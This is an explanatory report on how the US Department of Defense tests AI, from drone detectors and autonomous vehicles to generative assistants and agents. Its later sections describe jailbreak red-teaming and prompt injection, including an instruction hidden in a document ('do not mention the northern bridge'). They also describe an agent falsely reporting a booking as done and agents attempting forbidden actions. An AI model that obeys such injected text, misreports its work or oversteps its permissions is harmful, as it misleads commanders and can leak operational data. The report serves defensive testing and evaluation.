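A few live flights are not enough to show whether the simulation is accurate. If the detector finds 16 of 20 vehicles in live flights and 18 of 20 in the simulation, recall is ten percentage points higher in the simulation. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −12 to +32 points, so the simulation might be accurate or badly misleading. Even with unlimited simulated runs, testers would need about 60 independent live encounters to estimate the difference to within ten points either way.

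A detector can also have the same average recall in simulation and on live flights by coincidence. It might miss trucks in deep shadow on live flights and small trucks in the simulation. Testers who trusted that simulation would try to fix the wrong weakness. Testers also cannot assume that a simulation validated in light snow is accurate in a blizzard, although they often use simulation because they need to test rare conditions.

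The manual calls for validation to assess how faithfully a simulation represents the system's performance and environment. Testers must also track the versions of the simulation's hardware and software. If the simulation uses version 4 of the invented detector while the drones carry version 5, its results apply to a version the drones no longer use.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the department supply programmes and contractors with common, validated simulation tools, which could include shared models of the environment, friendly forces and enemy threats. Programmes would then not have to build similar tools separately, but a flaw in a shared tool, such as an unrealistic forest, could mislead every programme that used it. Each programme would still need to validate the tools for its own sensors.

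### Measuring people and machine together

The same model can produce very different results depending on the person who checks its reports. Of the invented detector's 1,094 reports, 95 were true and 999 were false, so its precision was 8.7%. If an analyst accepts a share *a* of the true reports and rejects a share *r* of the false ones, the precision after review is:

precision = (*a* × 95) / (*a* × 95 + (1 − *r*) × 999)

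Suppose the analyst accepts 98% of the true reports and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 93 true and 50 false reports remain, and precision rises to 65%. Under time pressure, the same analyst might reject only 70% of the false reports, which would let about 300 through and reduce precision to 24%. A trial with relaxed analysts could therefore greatly overstate how well the system would work under time pressure.

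*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong outputs too readily, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct ones too readily. After hundreds of false alarms, an analyst may start to dismiss everything. If the analyst accepted only 70% of the true reports, the team would find about 67 of the 100 vehicles, although the detector found 95.

To measure over-reliance, testers need to know what analysts would have decided without the machine. If analysts working alone see a vehicle in 4% of empty tiles, and similar analysts accept 30% of the machine's false reports on the same tiles, the reports probably account for most of the second group's mistakes. Testers can measure under-reliance the same way with tiles that contain vehicles. They should assign analysts to the two groups at random so that differences in skill do not distort the comparison.

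The goal is *calibrated trust*, meaning users rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says early testing of trust and human-machine teaming is critical to avoid costly rework. The 2024 manual also has testers evaluate whether confidence exists between users and the system. Confidence is a poor measure by itself, because users can be confident in a system that is often wrong. It is more useful when testers compare it with which of the system's mistakes users accept.

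The manual defines *workload* as how much work the system can handle, whereas most specialists in human performance use the word for the demands on the operator. A programme could meet the manual's definition by measuring images per second, without checking whether the analysts were exhausted. Another passage does call for measuring operators' thinking and physical responses. Testers could use a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, or give analysts a simple second task and see how much they slow down on it. Heart rate and pupil size can add evidence, but they also respond to heat, light and caffeine.

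The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for. For the hypothetical detector, testers could show analysts 40 images, half of which it misses, and ask which ones it will miss. A person who guesses will get about 20 right. An analyst who gets 22 right after a week of training has shown little sign of having learned when to distrust the detector.

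Testers can measure how well analysts recognise failures by causing a fault without telling them when to expect it. They might freeze the video for two minutes and record how many analysts notice, how long it takes and whether they respond correctly. Faults must be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes pay closer attention than they would on a normal shift. With one fault in each four-hour shift, 30 observations take 120 hours of analysts' time. An analyst's attention in the first half hour is a poor guide to their attention in the fourth hour, so a shorter trial would be less informative, though programmes will be tempted to run one.

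No complete standard set of these measures exists. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. Two programmes that report good teamwork may therefore mean different things by it.

### Testing vehicles that steer themselves

The September 2025 guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically in the world, but not decision aids for people. It would not cover the invented detector while the detector only sends images to an analyst, but it would if engineers used the detector to choose the drone's route. Its recommended methods include runtime assurance, cognitive instrumentation and task-based certification.

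**Runtime assurance** uses a monitor that watches the vehicle while it operates and switches to a simpler, safer controller when it gets close to a limit. Engineers can write the monitor's rules by hand, which makes it much easier to test than a learned model. Suppose the invented drone flies towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and needs half a second to respond. Its stopping distance is:

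speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

If the distance sensor can be wrong by five metres, the monitor has to take over at least 65 metres from the obstacle. Testers should check the assumptions as well as the software, because if a strong tailwind reduced braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone would need about 77 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. Testers should also count unnecessary takeovers, since a drone that keeps stopping for birds may not finish its mission.

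A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can define and sensors can measure. It can keep a drone inside a boundary, but it can't easily detect that the drone is following an ambulance instead of a military truck. If the monitor and the main controller share a camera, a camera fault may disable both.

**Cognitive instrumentation** records how the vehicle reached a decision. The guidebook describes autonomous operation as a loop in which the vehicle observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Testers could record the objects the drone's sensors detected, how the software classified them, the routes it considered and the one it chose. This record can reveal when the drone succeeded only by luck. For example, a drone that turns away from a fallen tree because it mistook the tree for a missile launcher has avoided the obstacle but may behave badly elsewhere. However, recording uses computing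 power that the vehicle may need, and a neural network's internal values are hard to interpret.

**Task-based certification** means approving a vehicle for particular tasks after it has shown that it can perform them, much as a pilot earns separate qualifications. The hypothetical drone might be approved to follow roads by day, then at night, while still being barred from landing on a moving ship. Units can then use it for the approved tasks without waiting for the rest. But a mission combines tasks. If the drone completes each of five tasks 98% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes all five only about 90% of the time (0.98^5). Switching between tasks may cause more failures, so testers also need to try whole missions.

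### What field trials have found

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, control software from the American defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) made the failure public in November. More than a dozen boats automatically went idle because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The idle boats became a danger to other vessels, although stopping is often a sensible response to a fault. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* recounts that crews spent the night towing them ashore and finished at nine the next morning. Four sailors added warnings to the Navy's routine follow-up report, which said company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

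In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that Anduril attributed what appears to be the same incident to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to surface because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. This is a fair defence of finding a fault in a trial, but it does not address the sailors' complaint about what the company had told the Navy beforehand.

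Two of Anduril's Altius drones, which can conduct surveillance or carry munitions, crashed in separate Air Force tests in November 2025. One launched from a plane over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and fell 8,000 feet, and the other spiralled to the ground. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes. Anduril called the failures described in the article isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those hours. Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed, and without that number the total flying time does not show how reliable the drone is.

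An older case shows why a realistic trial has to include enemy action. Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Sources told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and one said the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming. It redesigned the drone and delivered the new version, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. The company says Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests.

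Anduril's Ghost X drone crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025 because of what the company described as a rotor problem. The Army said the drone had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions but needed better power management in extreme cold. Testing only the drone's software would have missed both problems.

Anduril also says that one Army brigade flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 flights, and performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. Chomsky's article does not give the measure of effectiveness, the number of units compared or how similar they were. The brigade may also have had better training or an easier task, so the figure is weak evidence about the drone.

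A 2026 Navy exercise is a clearer example of successful integration, though the account in the magazine Seapower (2026) reads as if the company wrote it. Sonar from Ultra Maritime detected, tracked and classified medium and large underwater drones. An Anduril seabed system passed the tracks to Lattice, which sent them through the Navy's control system for uncrewed vehicles. Operators saw a live picture and received alerts without anyone relaying information by hand. The magazine calls the detections consistent, but to judge reliability, readers would need to know how many underwater drones passed, how many the sonar missed and how many false alerts it raised.

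Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet designed to work with crewed fighters, first flew in October 2025, 556 days after development began (Cushman, 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*). The flight began the test programme but did not measure how well the aircraft would do its job in combat.

### Changing safety rules and performance measures

CNAS proposes that the department adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems to make testing more efficient. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to protect, though its failure can still be very expensive or disrupt operations. Testers of the invented drone could fly it to the point of failure over an empty range and learn more in a week than from months of cautious flights. This seems reasonable for a cheap drone, but less attractive for the Navy's planned autonomous speedboats, which Reuters reporter David Jeans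 says could cost as much as a few million dollars each.

The main argument against looser rules is that people may be nearby even if nobody is on board. In one test, an operator on a dock accidentally sent a message that removed the safety lock on an uncrewed boat under tow. The boat switched to autonomous mode, and the towboat's captain ended up in the water with the boat heading towards him. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third boat rescued the man, who was not seriously injured, according to a press account in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*. The incident lasted three minutes, and engineers later added a physical button to prevent a repeat. In August 2025, an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire, according to The Daily Upside.

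These accidents are a reason to separate the rules on crashes in empty areas from the rules on bystanders, support crews and fire. The department could accept more of those crashes while keeping the other rules strict. It could also require a physical lock before anyone approaches a vehicle. Such a policy would fit CNAS's recommendation, which does not propose ignoring the danger to people.

CNAS also wants programme offices to keep revising their main performance measures with testers and operators. It argues that technical measures may not match performance in operations, and that mission plans change as a system develops. For example, if the developer of the invented detector raises recall from 90% to 94% by accepting many more false alarms, the analysts' queue may grow so long that the unit finds convoys later than before. A team that noticed this should measure how long it takes to find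 a convoy, even if the original test strategy mentioned only recall.

The danger is that a programme's managers will change the measure because they dislike the result. Suppose the hypothetical detector has to find 90% of vehicles and finds 82%. If the managers then stop counting small vehicles, the score might rise to 91% with no change to the model. The users may really have lost interest in small vehicles, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was why the measure changed.

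A programme can reduce this risk if whoever approves its test strategy also approves any new measure before anyone sees the results it will apply to. Testers can then report the old and new measures on the same trials, and keep at least one mission measure unchanged throughout. This would take little extra work for the invented detector, because testers could calculate both scores from the same footage. The approach offers less protection for programmes outside the oversight list, because their approver is less independent.

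## Testing generative models and AI agents

Generative AI produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots run on *language models*, which write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An *AI agent* is a language model inside software that lets it act, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages. Military staff already use such models, but the department's binding manual on AI testing does not cover them.

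### What the 2024 manual leaves out

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual excludes reinforcement learning as well as generative AI. It therefore does not cover a drone that learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator, although autonomous vehicles are one of its main subjects.

Despite the exclusion, the manual tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. A detector that only draws boxes on images does not generate content in this sense, so the requirement seems to have little application.

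It could matter for a mixed system. Suppose the unit with the invented vehicle detector also gets an assistant built on a commercial language model. Every morning, the assistant summarizes the detector's results and patrol reports. (The assistant and all its figures are invented too.) The manual covers the detector but not the assistant, and it does not explain how to treat a system that contains both. A careful team would test the detector under the manual and use the mention of hallucinations as a reason to test the summaries as well.

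The manual's definition would not cover every false statement. If a patrol report wrongly describes a bridge as open, an assistant that repeats the mistake is faithful to its source but misleads the commander. If the assistant adds from its training data that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes, the claim may be true, but the report does not support it. Testers should count false statements and unsupported statements separately, because better source documents would fix errors like the first but would not stop the assistant from adding unsupported claims.

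### Which rules apply in the meantime

Later guidance, including the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, had not closed the gap by mid-2026. The exclusion depends on the type of AI, so it applies both to GenAI.mil, the website that offers the department's staff commercial language models, and to models on classified networks. More general rules still apply. Instruction 5000.98 requires operational testing of the systems it covers but has no procedures for language models. The February 2026 cyber manual requires security testing of every system, and the network that hosts a model needs its own authorisation. But a unit that subscribes to a commercial service may have no programme office or test strategy for it, in which case nobody is clearly responsible for checking that the service works for the mission. The department may also have unpublished test rules for classified models.

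Two days after the manual came out, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a toolkit to guide project leaders. The toolkit provides questions and assessments for each stage of a product's life. Much of it comes from a 2023 toolkit on responsible AI, to which CDAO added 33 tools for the risks of generative AI. A prescreening guide helps users decide whether they need generative AI at all. If the invented unit only wants a daily count of vehicles on each road, ordinary software can total the detector's reports without fabricating anything. CDAO describes the toolkit as a technical resource, and the announcement sets no minimum performance for models.

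### Why the methods for detectors transfer poorly

A request to summarise last night's patrol reports has many acceptable answers, whereas each image tile in the detector's test had only one. A bad summary can omit a fact, invent one or present a rumour as certain. Testers can measure something like precision and recall by breaking the summary into separate statements. If the sources support 18 of its 20 statements, its precision is 90%. If it includes 12 of the 15 facts that experts consider essential, its recall is 80%. Recall therefore depends on which facts the experts choose, and other experts might choose differently.

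The same model may draft contracts in one office and summarise intelligence in another. A high score on drafting contracts provides little evidence of how well it summarises intelligence, so testers need a separate set of tasks for each important use.

Vendors update commercial models often, and the department wants new ones available to its staff within 30 days of release. An update can raise a model's average score and still break tasks that used to work. For example, the hypothetical assistant's score could rise from 328 to 336 out of 400 tasks (82% to 84%) because an update fixed 38 tasks and broke 30. Users who relied on those 30 would be worse off. Testers should therefore compare the two versions task by task and ask the vendor to keep the old version available until they finish.

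Leakage of test questions into a language model's training data is called *contamination*. Suppose a model was trained on 30% of the questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the new ones. Its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%, or 70.5%, which overstates its ability on new questions by 10.5 percentage points. Language models train on so much public text that any published benchmark may be contaminated. The US standards institute NIST reduces this risk in one of its evaluation programmes by testing models on unreleased data. Military testers could write new tasks, but if they send them to a model on the vendor's computers, the vendor may keep a copy. The tasks stay secret only if the testers control the computers or have a contract that stops the vendor from storing and reusing the tasks.

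Few public benchmarks resemble military work. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that defence benchmarks make up only about 2% of the total, and most of those concern text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. It criticises CDAO's test guidelines for lacking an active collection of benchmarks for military tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for a central hub, led by CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, to supply standard benchmarks that the department could enforce. Common benchmarks would make vendors easier to compare. But Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how AI performs in real use, so the department would still need trials with users even if it had a hub.

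Finally, testers may have no access to the model's parameters or training data. The manual's rules on obtaining access through the contract do not cover generative AI, and vendors of the leading commercial models usually sell access to the model's answers while keeping the parameters secret. Testers then cannot directly calculate which inputs would mislead the model, as a red team could with the detector, or search the training data for their test questions.

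### Scoring answers when several could be right

Testers could start by collecting 200 real requests from the unit that will use the hypothetical assistant, along with the documents the assistant would have had. Experts would then write down what a good answer must contain and which mistakes would make it unacceptable. For example, a summary might fail for leaving out a convoy, but it would not fail for an awkward sentence.

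Experts often disagree about the same answer, so at least two should mark a sample independently. Suppose two experts each accept 80 of 100 summaries and give the same mark to 80 of them. That sounds like good agreement, but two people who accepted 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

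A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these experts need clearer marking rules before anyone relies on their scores.

Marking is also slow. At 15 minutes each, 200 summaries take 50 hours, and the experts have to repeat the work for every new version. Testers can use a second language model as a grader instead, but then they have to measure the grader's own errors. If *p* is the true share of acceptable answers, *s* is the share of acceptable answers that the grader accepts, and *f* is the share of unacceptable answers that it accepts, then:

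measured score = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *s* is 95% and *f* is 20%, an assistant whose answers are acceptable 60% of the time would score 65%. Testers can estimate *s* and *f* by having experts mark some of the same answers, then reverse the formula to estimate the true percentage of acceptable answers.

The estimates may not hold for another model, because graders can favour long or fluent answers, or text that resembles their own. Suppose assistant A is right 70% of the time and the grader accepts 10% of its wrong answers. Assistant B is right 60% of the time, but its more fluent writing leads the grader to accept 35% of its wrong answers. If the grader still accepts 95% of right answers (*s*) from both, A scores 69.5% and B scores 71%, even though B is less accurate. Experts should therefore check a random sample of each model's answers, and check again after an update to the assistant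 or the grader.

### Repeating each task

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Testers can estimate a model's average score by running each task once, but they need to run each task several times to measure how consistent the model is.

Two assistants can each score 80% on 100 tasks but differ in consistency. The first might always succeed at the same 80 tasks and always fail at the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If testers run each task five times, the first assistant will succeed every time on 80 tasks, and the second on only about 33 (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The first is easier to use safely because the unit can learn which 20 tasks not to give it.

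Testers need a variety of tasks, even if they run each one many times. If they run 50 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.6, the formula used for video frames from the same clip shows that the 500 results are worth about 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or 78, independent ones. Testers should also use the settings that the unit will use, because a setting that makes the model less random could make it look more consistent than it will be in service.

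### Comparing people with and without the assistant

A summary that scores well by itself may not help the analyst who has to check it. Testers can give the same reports to analysts working alone, to the assistant alone, and to analysts who use the assistant. In a trial with the invented assistant, the results might look like this:

| Who writes the summary | Essential facts included, out of 100 | False statements | Time |
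|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 80 | 2 | 60 minutes |
| Assistant alone | 88 | 9 | 1 minute |
| Analysts with the assistant | 87 | 5 | 25 minutes |

With the assistant, the analysts work faster and include more of the essential facts, but they also let through more false statements than they would have made alone. A unit that needs a quick overview might accept this, but one that uses the summaries to choose targets should not. The targeting unit might do better to have the assistant check human-written summaries.

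Testers should also find out what the analysts do with the 35 minutes they save. If they spend the time checking doubtful reports, the benefit to the mission is larger than the table shows. But if their commander gives them more summaries to approve, they may check each one less carefully, and the number of false statements could rise.

### Red teams and the military medicine pilot

Red teams attack a language model mostly by writing prompts. They try to *jailbreak* it, which means getting answers that its rules prohibit, for instance by presenting the question as part of a story. They also look for failures that ordinary users could cause by accident, such as an answer that repeats a mistake from a leading question.

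CDAO has tried this with large groups of people in its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. The first exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty. The second, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was on military medicine. According to OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot.

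CDAO announced in January 2025 that the participants had reported more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", or about four each (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025). Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many conversations the participants had. If there were 800 separate failures, the rate would be 20% in 4,000 conversations and 2% in 40,000. Participants may also have reported the same problem several times, and some of the potential problems may not have been real. Even a correct rate would not predict how often the models fail in normal use, because the participants were trying to make them fail.

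The choice of participants was probably the best part of the design. A clinician can notice that a summary leaves out a drug allergy, which a security specialist might miss. For the same reason, the red team for the invented assistant should include analysts who know the area it writes about. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department planned to use the findings to build datasets for testing other models. This would make the exercise more useful, provided vendors do not get the datasets and train their models on them.

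### Prompt injection

The hypothetical assistant reads documents from other people, and an enemy could have written some of them. In a prompt injection attack, the enemy hides an instruction such as "do not mention the northern bridge" in one of these documents, perhaps in white text on a white page. The attack can work because a language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those that someone quoted, forged or hid.

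A small chance of success adds up quickly when a model reads many documents. If each document has a 1% chance of carrying out a successful injection, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 documents is:

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87, or about 87%

To keep that chance below 5%, the risk per document would have to be below about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need almost 11,700 independent trials without a single success.

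The total risk depends heavily on whether the attacks succeed independently. If an enemy plants the same sentence in all 200 documents, and that sentence has a 1% chance of working on this model at all, the total risk stays close to 1%. An enemy who can plant only ten documents, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 10% chance that at least one works. Testers therefore need to estimate how many documents the enemy can reach as well as how often an attack works.

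To measure the success rate, testers can plant a harmless instruction, such as "include the word 'heron'", and count how many summaries contain the word. They should vary the instruction's wording, language and position, since a defence may catch only familiar forms. Military documents make defence harder because legitimate orders are full of instructions. A filter that removed every command from the assistant's sources might delete the order for a patrol to avoid the bridge, so testers also need to check what the filter removes from ordinary documents.

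### Testing agents

An injected instruction does more damage if the model can act on it. Suppose the unit turns its hypothetical assistant into an agent that can search files, propose drone flights and send messages. A successful injection could then make the agent send patrol routes to the enemy, whereas before it could only corrupt a summary.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, says that testing agents requires extra attention to the agent's reliability, the design of its *scaffolding* (the software that connects the model to its tools and memory) and the configuration of the *sandbox* (the closed environment in which testers run it). A test result applies to the model and the scaffolding together, so testers need to run new tests if either changes.

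Permissions are a good place to start, because they limit what a mistake can do. For the invented agent, testers might try the following:

| Action | Permission | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Read patrol reports | Only those of its own unit | Put another unit's report in the search results and see whether the agent can open it |
| Propose drone flights | An analyst must approve each one | Plant an instruction to launch immediately |
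| Send messages | Only to three addresses | Plant a request to copy the summary to a fourth address |
| Delete files | Never | Fill the storage and ask the agent to make room |

These limits withstand injection better when the unit enforces them in separate software rather than in the agent's instructions. A successful injection can override an instruction such as "send messages only to these addresses", but software that rejects every other address will block the message whatever the agent tries. Testers should measure how often the agent attempts a forbidden action and how often the software stops it. If the agent attempts one in 2% of 1,000 runs, the software is tested only 20 times, which is too few to show that it is dependable. Testers can instead send thousands of forbidden requests directly to the software.

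Agents can also choose the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong details, such as by swapping latitude and longitude in a flight request. After each run, testers should check the booking system, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the booking failed. Small errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 55% chance of completing 30 independent steps without an error. If it notices and repairs half its errors, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors is about 74%. It therefore makes sense to break a tool deliberately during some runs and see whether the agent recovers, stops and asks for help, or continues as if the tool had worked.

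Investigators will need a log of every document the agent read, every tool it used and the result, each human approval, and the model version. The log must be stored where the agent cannot change it. A language model's explanation of its own actions is also generated text and may not match the real cause. Testers can check the log by planting a prompt injection in one of 50 documents, letting the agent act on it, and asking someone who did not see the test to identify the document using only the log. If that person cannot, the log needs more detail.

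A sandbox has to be realistic but have no connection to real systems. If every file in it is obviously fake, the agent may behave differently than it would on the unit's network. If the test copy still has working passwords for the real message system, a planted instruction could cause the agent to send a real message. Testers should try to escape the sandbox themselves before putting the agent in it.

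### The call for an evaluation harness

On 11 March 2026, the department's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system to do much of this work. They named the request MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) gives the fullest account. The government wanted benchmarks for its own work and an *evaluation harness*, which is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, and records and scores the results.

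ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes the standards for the benchmarks, and the defence correspondent Michael Peck reports further requirements for the harness. The main ones would apply to the invented assistant like this:

| Requirement | Possible use on the invented assistant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the capabilities a mission needs and break them into measurable tasks | Divide summary writing into finding reports, choosing facts and stating doubts | An assistant can do each part well and the whole job badly |
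| Clear scoring, with fair baselines from open models | Compare the assistant with a model that the government runs itself | Somebody has to decide what score is good enough |
| Resistance to gaming | Keep tasks secret and replace them regularly | New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| No advantage for any vendor or type of model | Give three vendors' models the same documents and tools | Each model may need different instructions to do its best |
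| Use on unclassified, classified and isolated networks | Test with real patrol reports on a secret network | Many commercial models run only on the vendor's computers |
| Automatic testing of new models, with continuous monitoring | Run all tasks on the night a new version arrives | Automatic graders make mistakes |
| Simulation of stress and poor networks | Cut the connection halfway through a summary | The simulated faults may not match those in the field |
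| Automated red-teaming with hostile prompts | Try 10,000 known injections | A list of known attacks contains no new ones |
| Safe auditing of agents | Record every tool the agent uses in a sandbox | A sandbox leaves out parts of the real network |
| Expert review of people alone, AI alone and both together | Measure workload, usability and mission results | Analysts' time is scarce |

The request for open models as baselines is particularly useful because the government can keep a copy of an open model's parameters and test the same unchanged model for years. If that model's score drops from 70% to 62% when testers replace the tasks, the new tasks are probably harder, and testers can allow for this when they judge the commercial models.

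The list also covers much of what CDAO's existing tool suite, JATIC, lacks, because CDAO began that project with image models. But a harness only runs tests, which someone still has to design. The request asks vendors for a method of creating benchmarks at every classification level, but only people who do the work can decide what, for example, a good intelligence summary contains.

Companies had until 24 March, less than two weeks, to respond. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) used its general process for this request, described in *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026). Companies submit a short brief, then make a pitch, then write a full proposal. DIU may then award a contract but does not have to. It is unclear whether DIU chose a company for MYSTIC DEPOT, and no results from a working harness appear to be public.

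### What Congress has required

The annual defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, may do more to close the gap than the harness. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Secretary of Defense must set up a team, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and documentation rules. The section does not exclude generative AI, and it makes the head of CDAO responsible for department-wide guidance on commercial models.

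A separate provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide policy on AI security. It names prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering and data leakage among the threats that the policy must address, and calls for standards on testing and monitoring. The two sections set these deadlines:

| Date | What is due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The assessment team | 1533 |
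| 16 June 2026 (180 days after enactment) | The AI security policy | 1512 |
| 31 August 2026 | A report to Congress on current AI security practices and gaps | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | The assessment framework | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems | 1533 |

It is unclear whether the department met the three deadlines in 2026. Section 1533 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each step, but the briefings do not have to be public. Renaming CDAO in November 2026 may have complicated the work, since the act assigns these duties to the office's head by the old title.

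The definition of a major AI system leaves out many tools. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other department functions, and it affects an important information system. GenAI.mil very probably has enough users. The invented assistant, with 60 users, does not, and neither would a model that cues a weapon for a few dozen crews, although its mistakes could kill people. But the act tells the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so the team could still write the framework to cover small but dangerous systems.

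Two omissions in Section 1533 could also weaken the assessments. The section does not specify what happens to a system that performs poorly, and it does not name the operational test office as a member of the team, although the Secretary may add it. The people who know most about independent testing could therefore have little say in how the department tests language models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that Section 1532 of the act bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several countries, including China and Russia. The Secretary can waive the ban for research and evaluation, so a red team could still get permission to study a model that an enemy might use. Section 6603 gives the intelligence agencies the parallel task of setting risk-based testing standards for common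 uses of AI, according to Lawfare.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the version a House subcommittee released in May 2026, would have staff and contractors report AI incidents and weaknesses to one designated official. These would include near misses and failures during testing. If a problem needed a department-wide response, the official would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before anyone continued using the system. The bill would also protect people who report in good faith and require an annual unclassified report through 2031 with the number of incidents and the main trends. Those reports would give outsiders some of the figures that are missing today, though a rising count could mean either more failures or more honest reporting.

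The same version would require the head of CDAO to create a framework for deploying AI models quickly, and the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force. The updated policies would have to cover testing and "rapid revalidation". Rapid revalidation suits models that change every few weeks, but it could also pressure testers to repeat only the quickest tests.

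The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026 and kept the incident programme in it, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to start debate on its own version. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate version would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and standardise how the services manage cyber risk. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

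## What test results contribute to legal compliance

US forces can break the law with a weapon that passed every test Congress requires, and they can use a poorly tested one lawfully. The statutory testing duties mainly concern large programmes before full production. The *law of war*, which consists of the treaties and customs that limit how armed forces fight, binds commanders whatever the size of the programme. Test results bear on three legal questions, and different people answer them:

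| Legal question | Who answers it | What test results contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the department do the testing that the statutes require? | The director of the operational test office, in reports to the Secretary and Congress | Nearly the whole answer | Whether the weapon is lawful |
| Is the weapon lawful in itself? | A lawyer, in a weapons review | Whether crews can direct it at a chosen target, and what it does when it hits | How it behaves in conditions nobody tested |
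| Is a particular attack lawful? | The commander, usually with a lawyer's advice | How often the weapon makes mistakes in similar conditions | Who is near the target that day, and how much the attack matters |

### The US weapons review

In a weapons review, a lawyer examines whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully. The US Department of Defense told SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, that it reviews the weapons it intends to buy for consistency with US law and the country's international obligations, including arms control treaties and the law of war. The requirement comes from department policy, mainly Directive 5000.01 on acquisition and Directive 2311.01 on the law of war.

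An authorised attorney must conduct the legal review, but the department prescribes no single procedure, so the services organise their own. Under the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), Army programmes submit weapons, including cyber weapons, to the National Security Law Division in the office of the Army's top lawyer, or to another office that lawyer designates.

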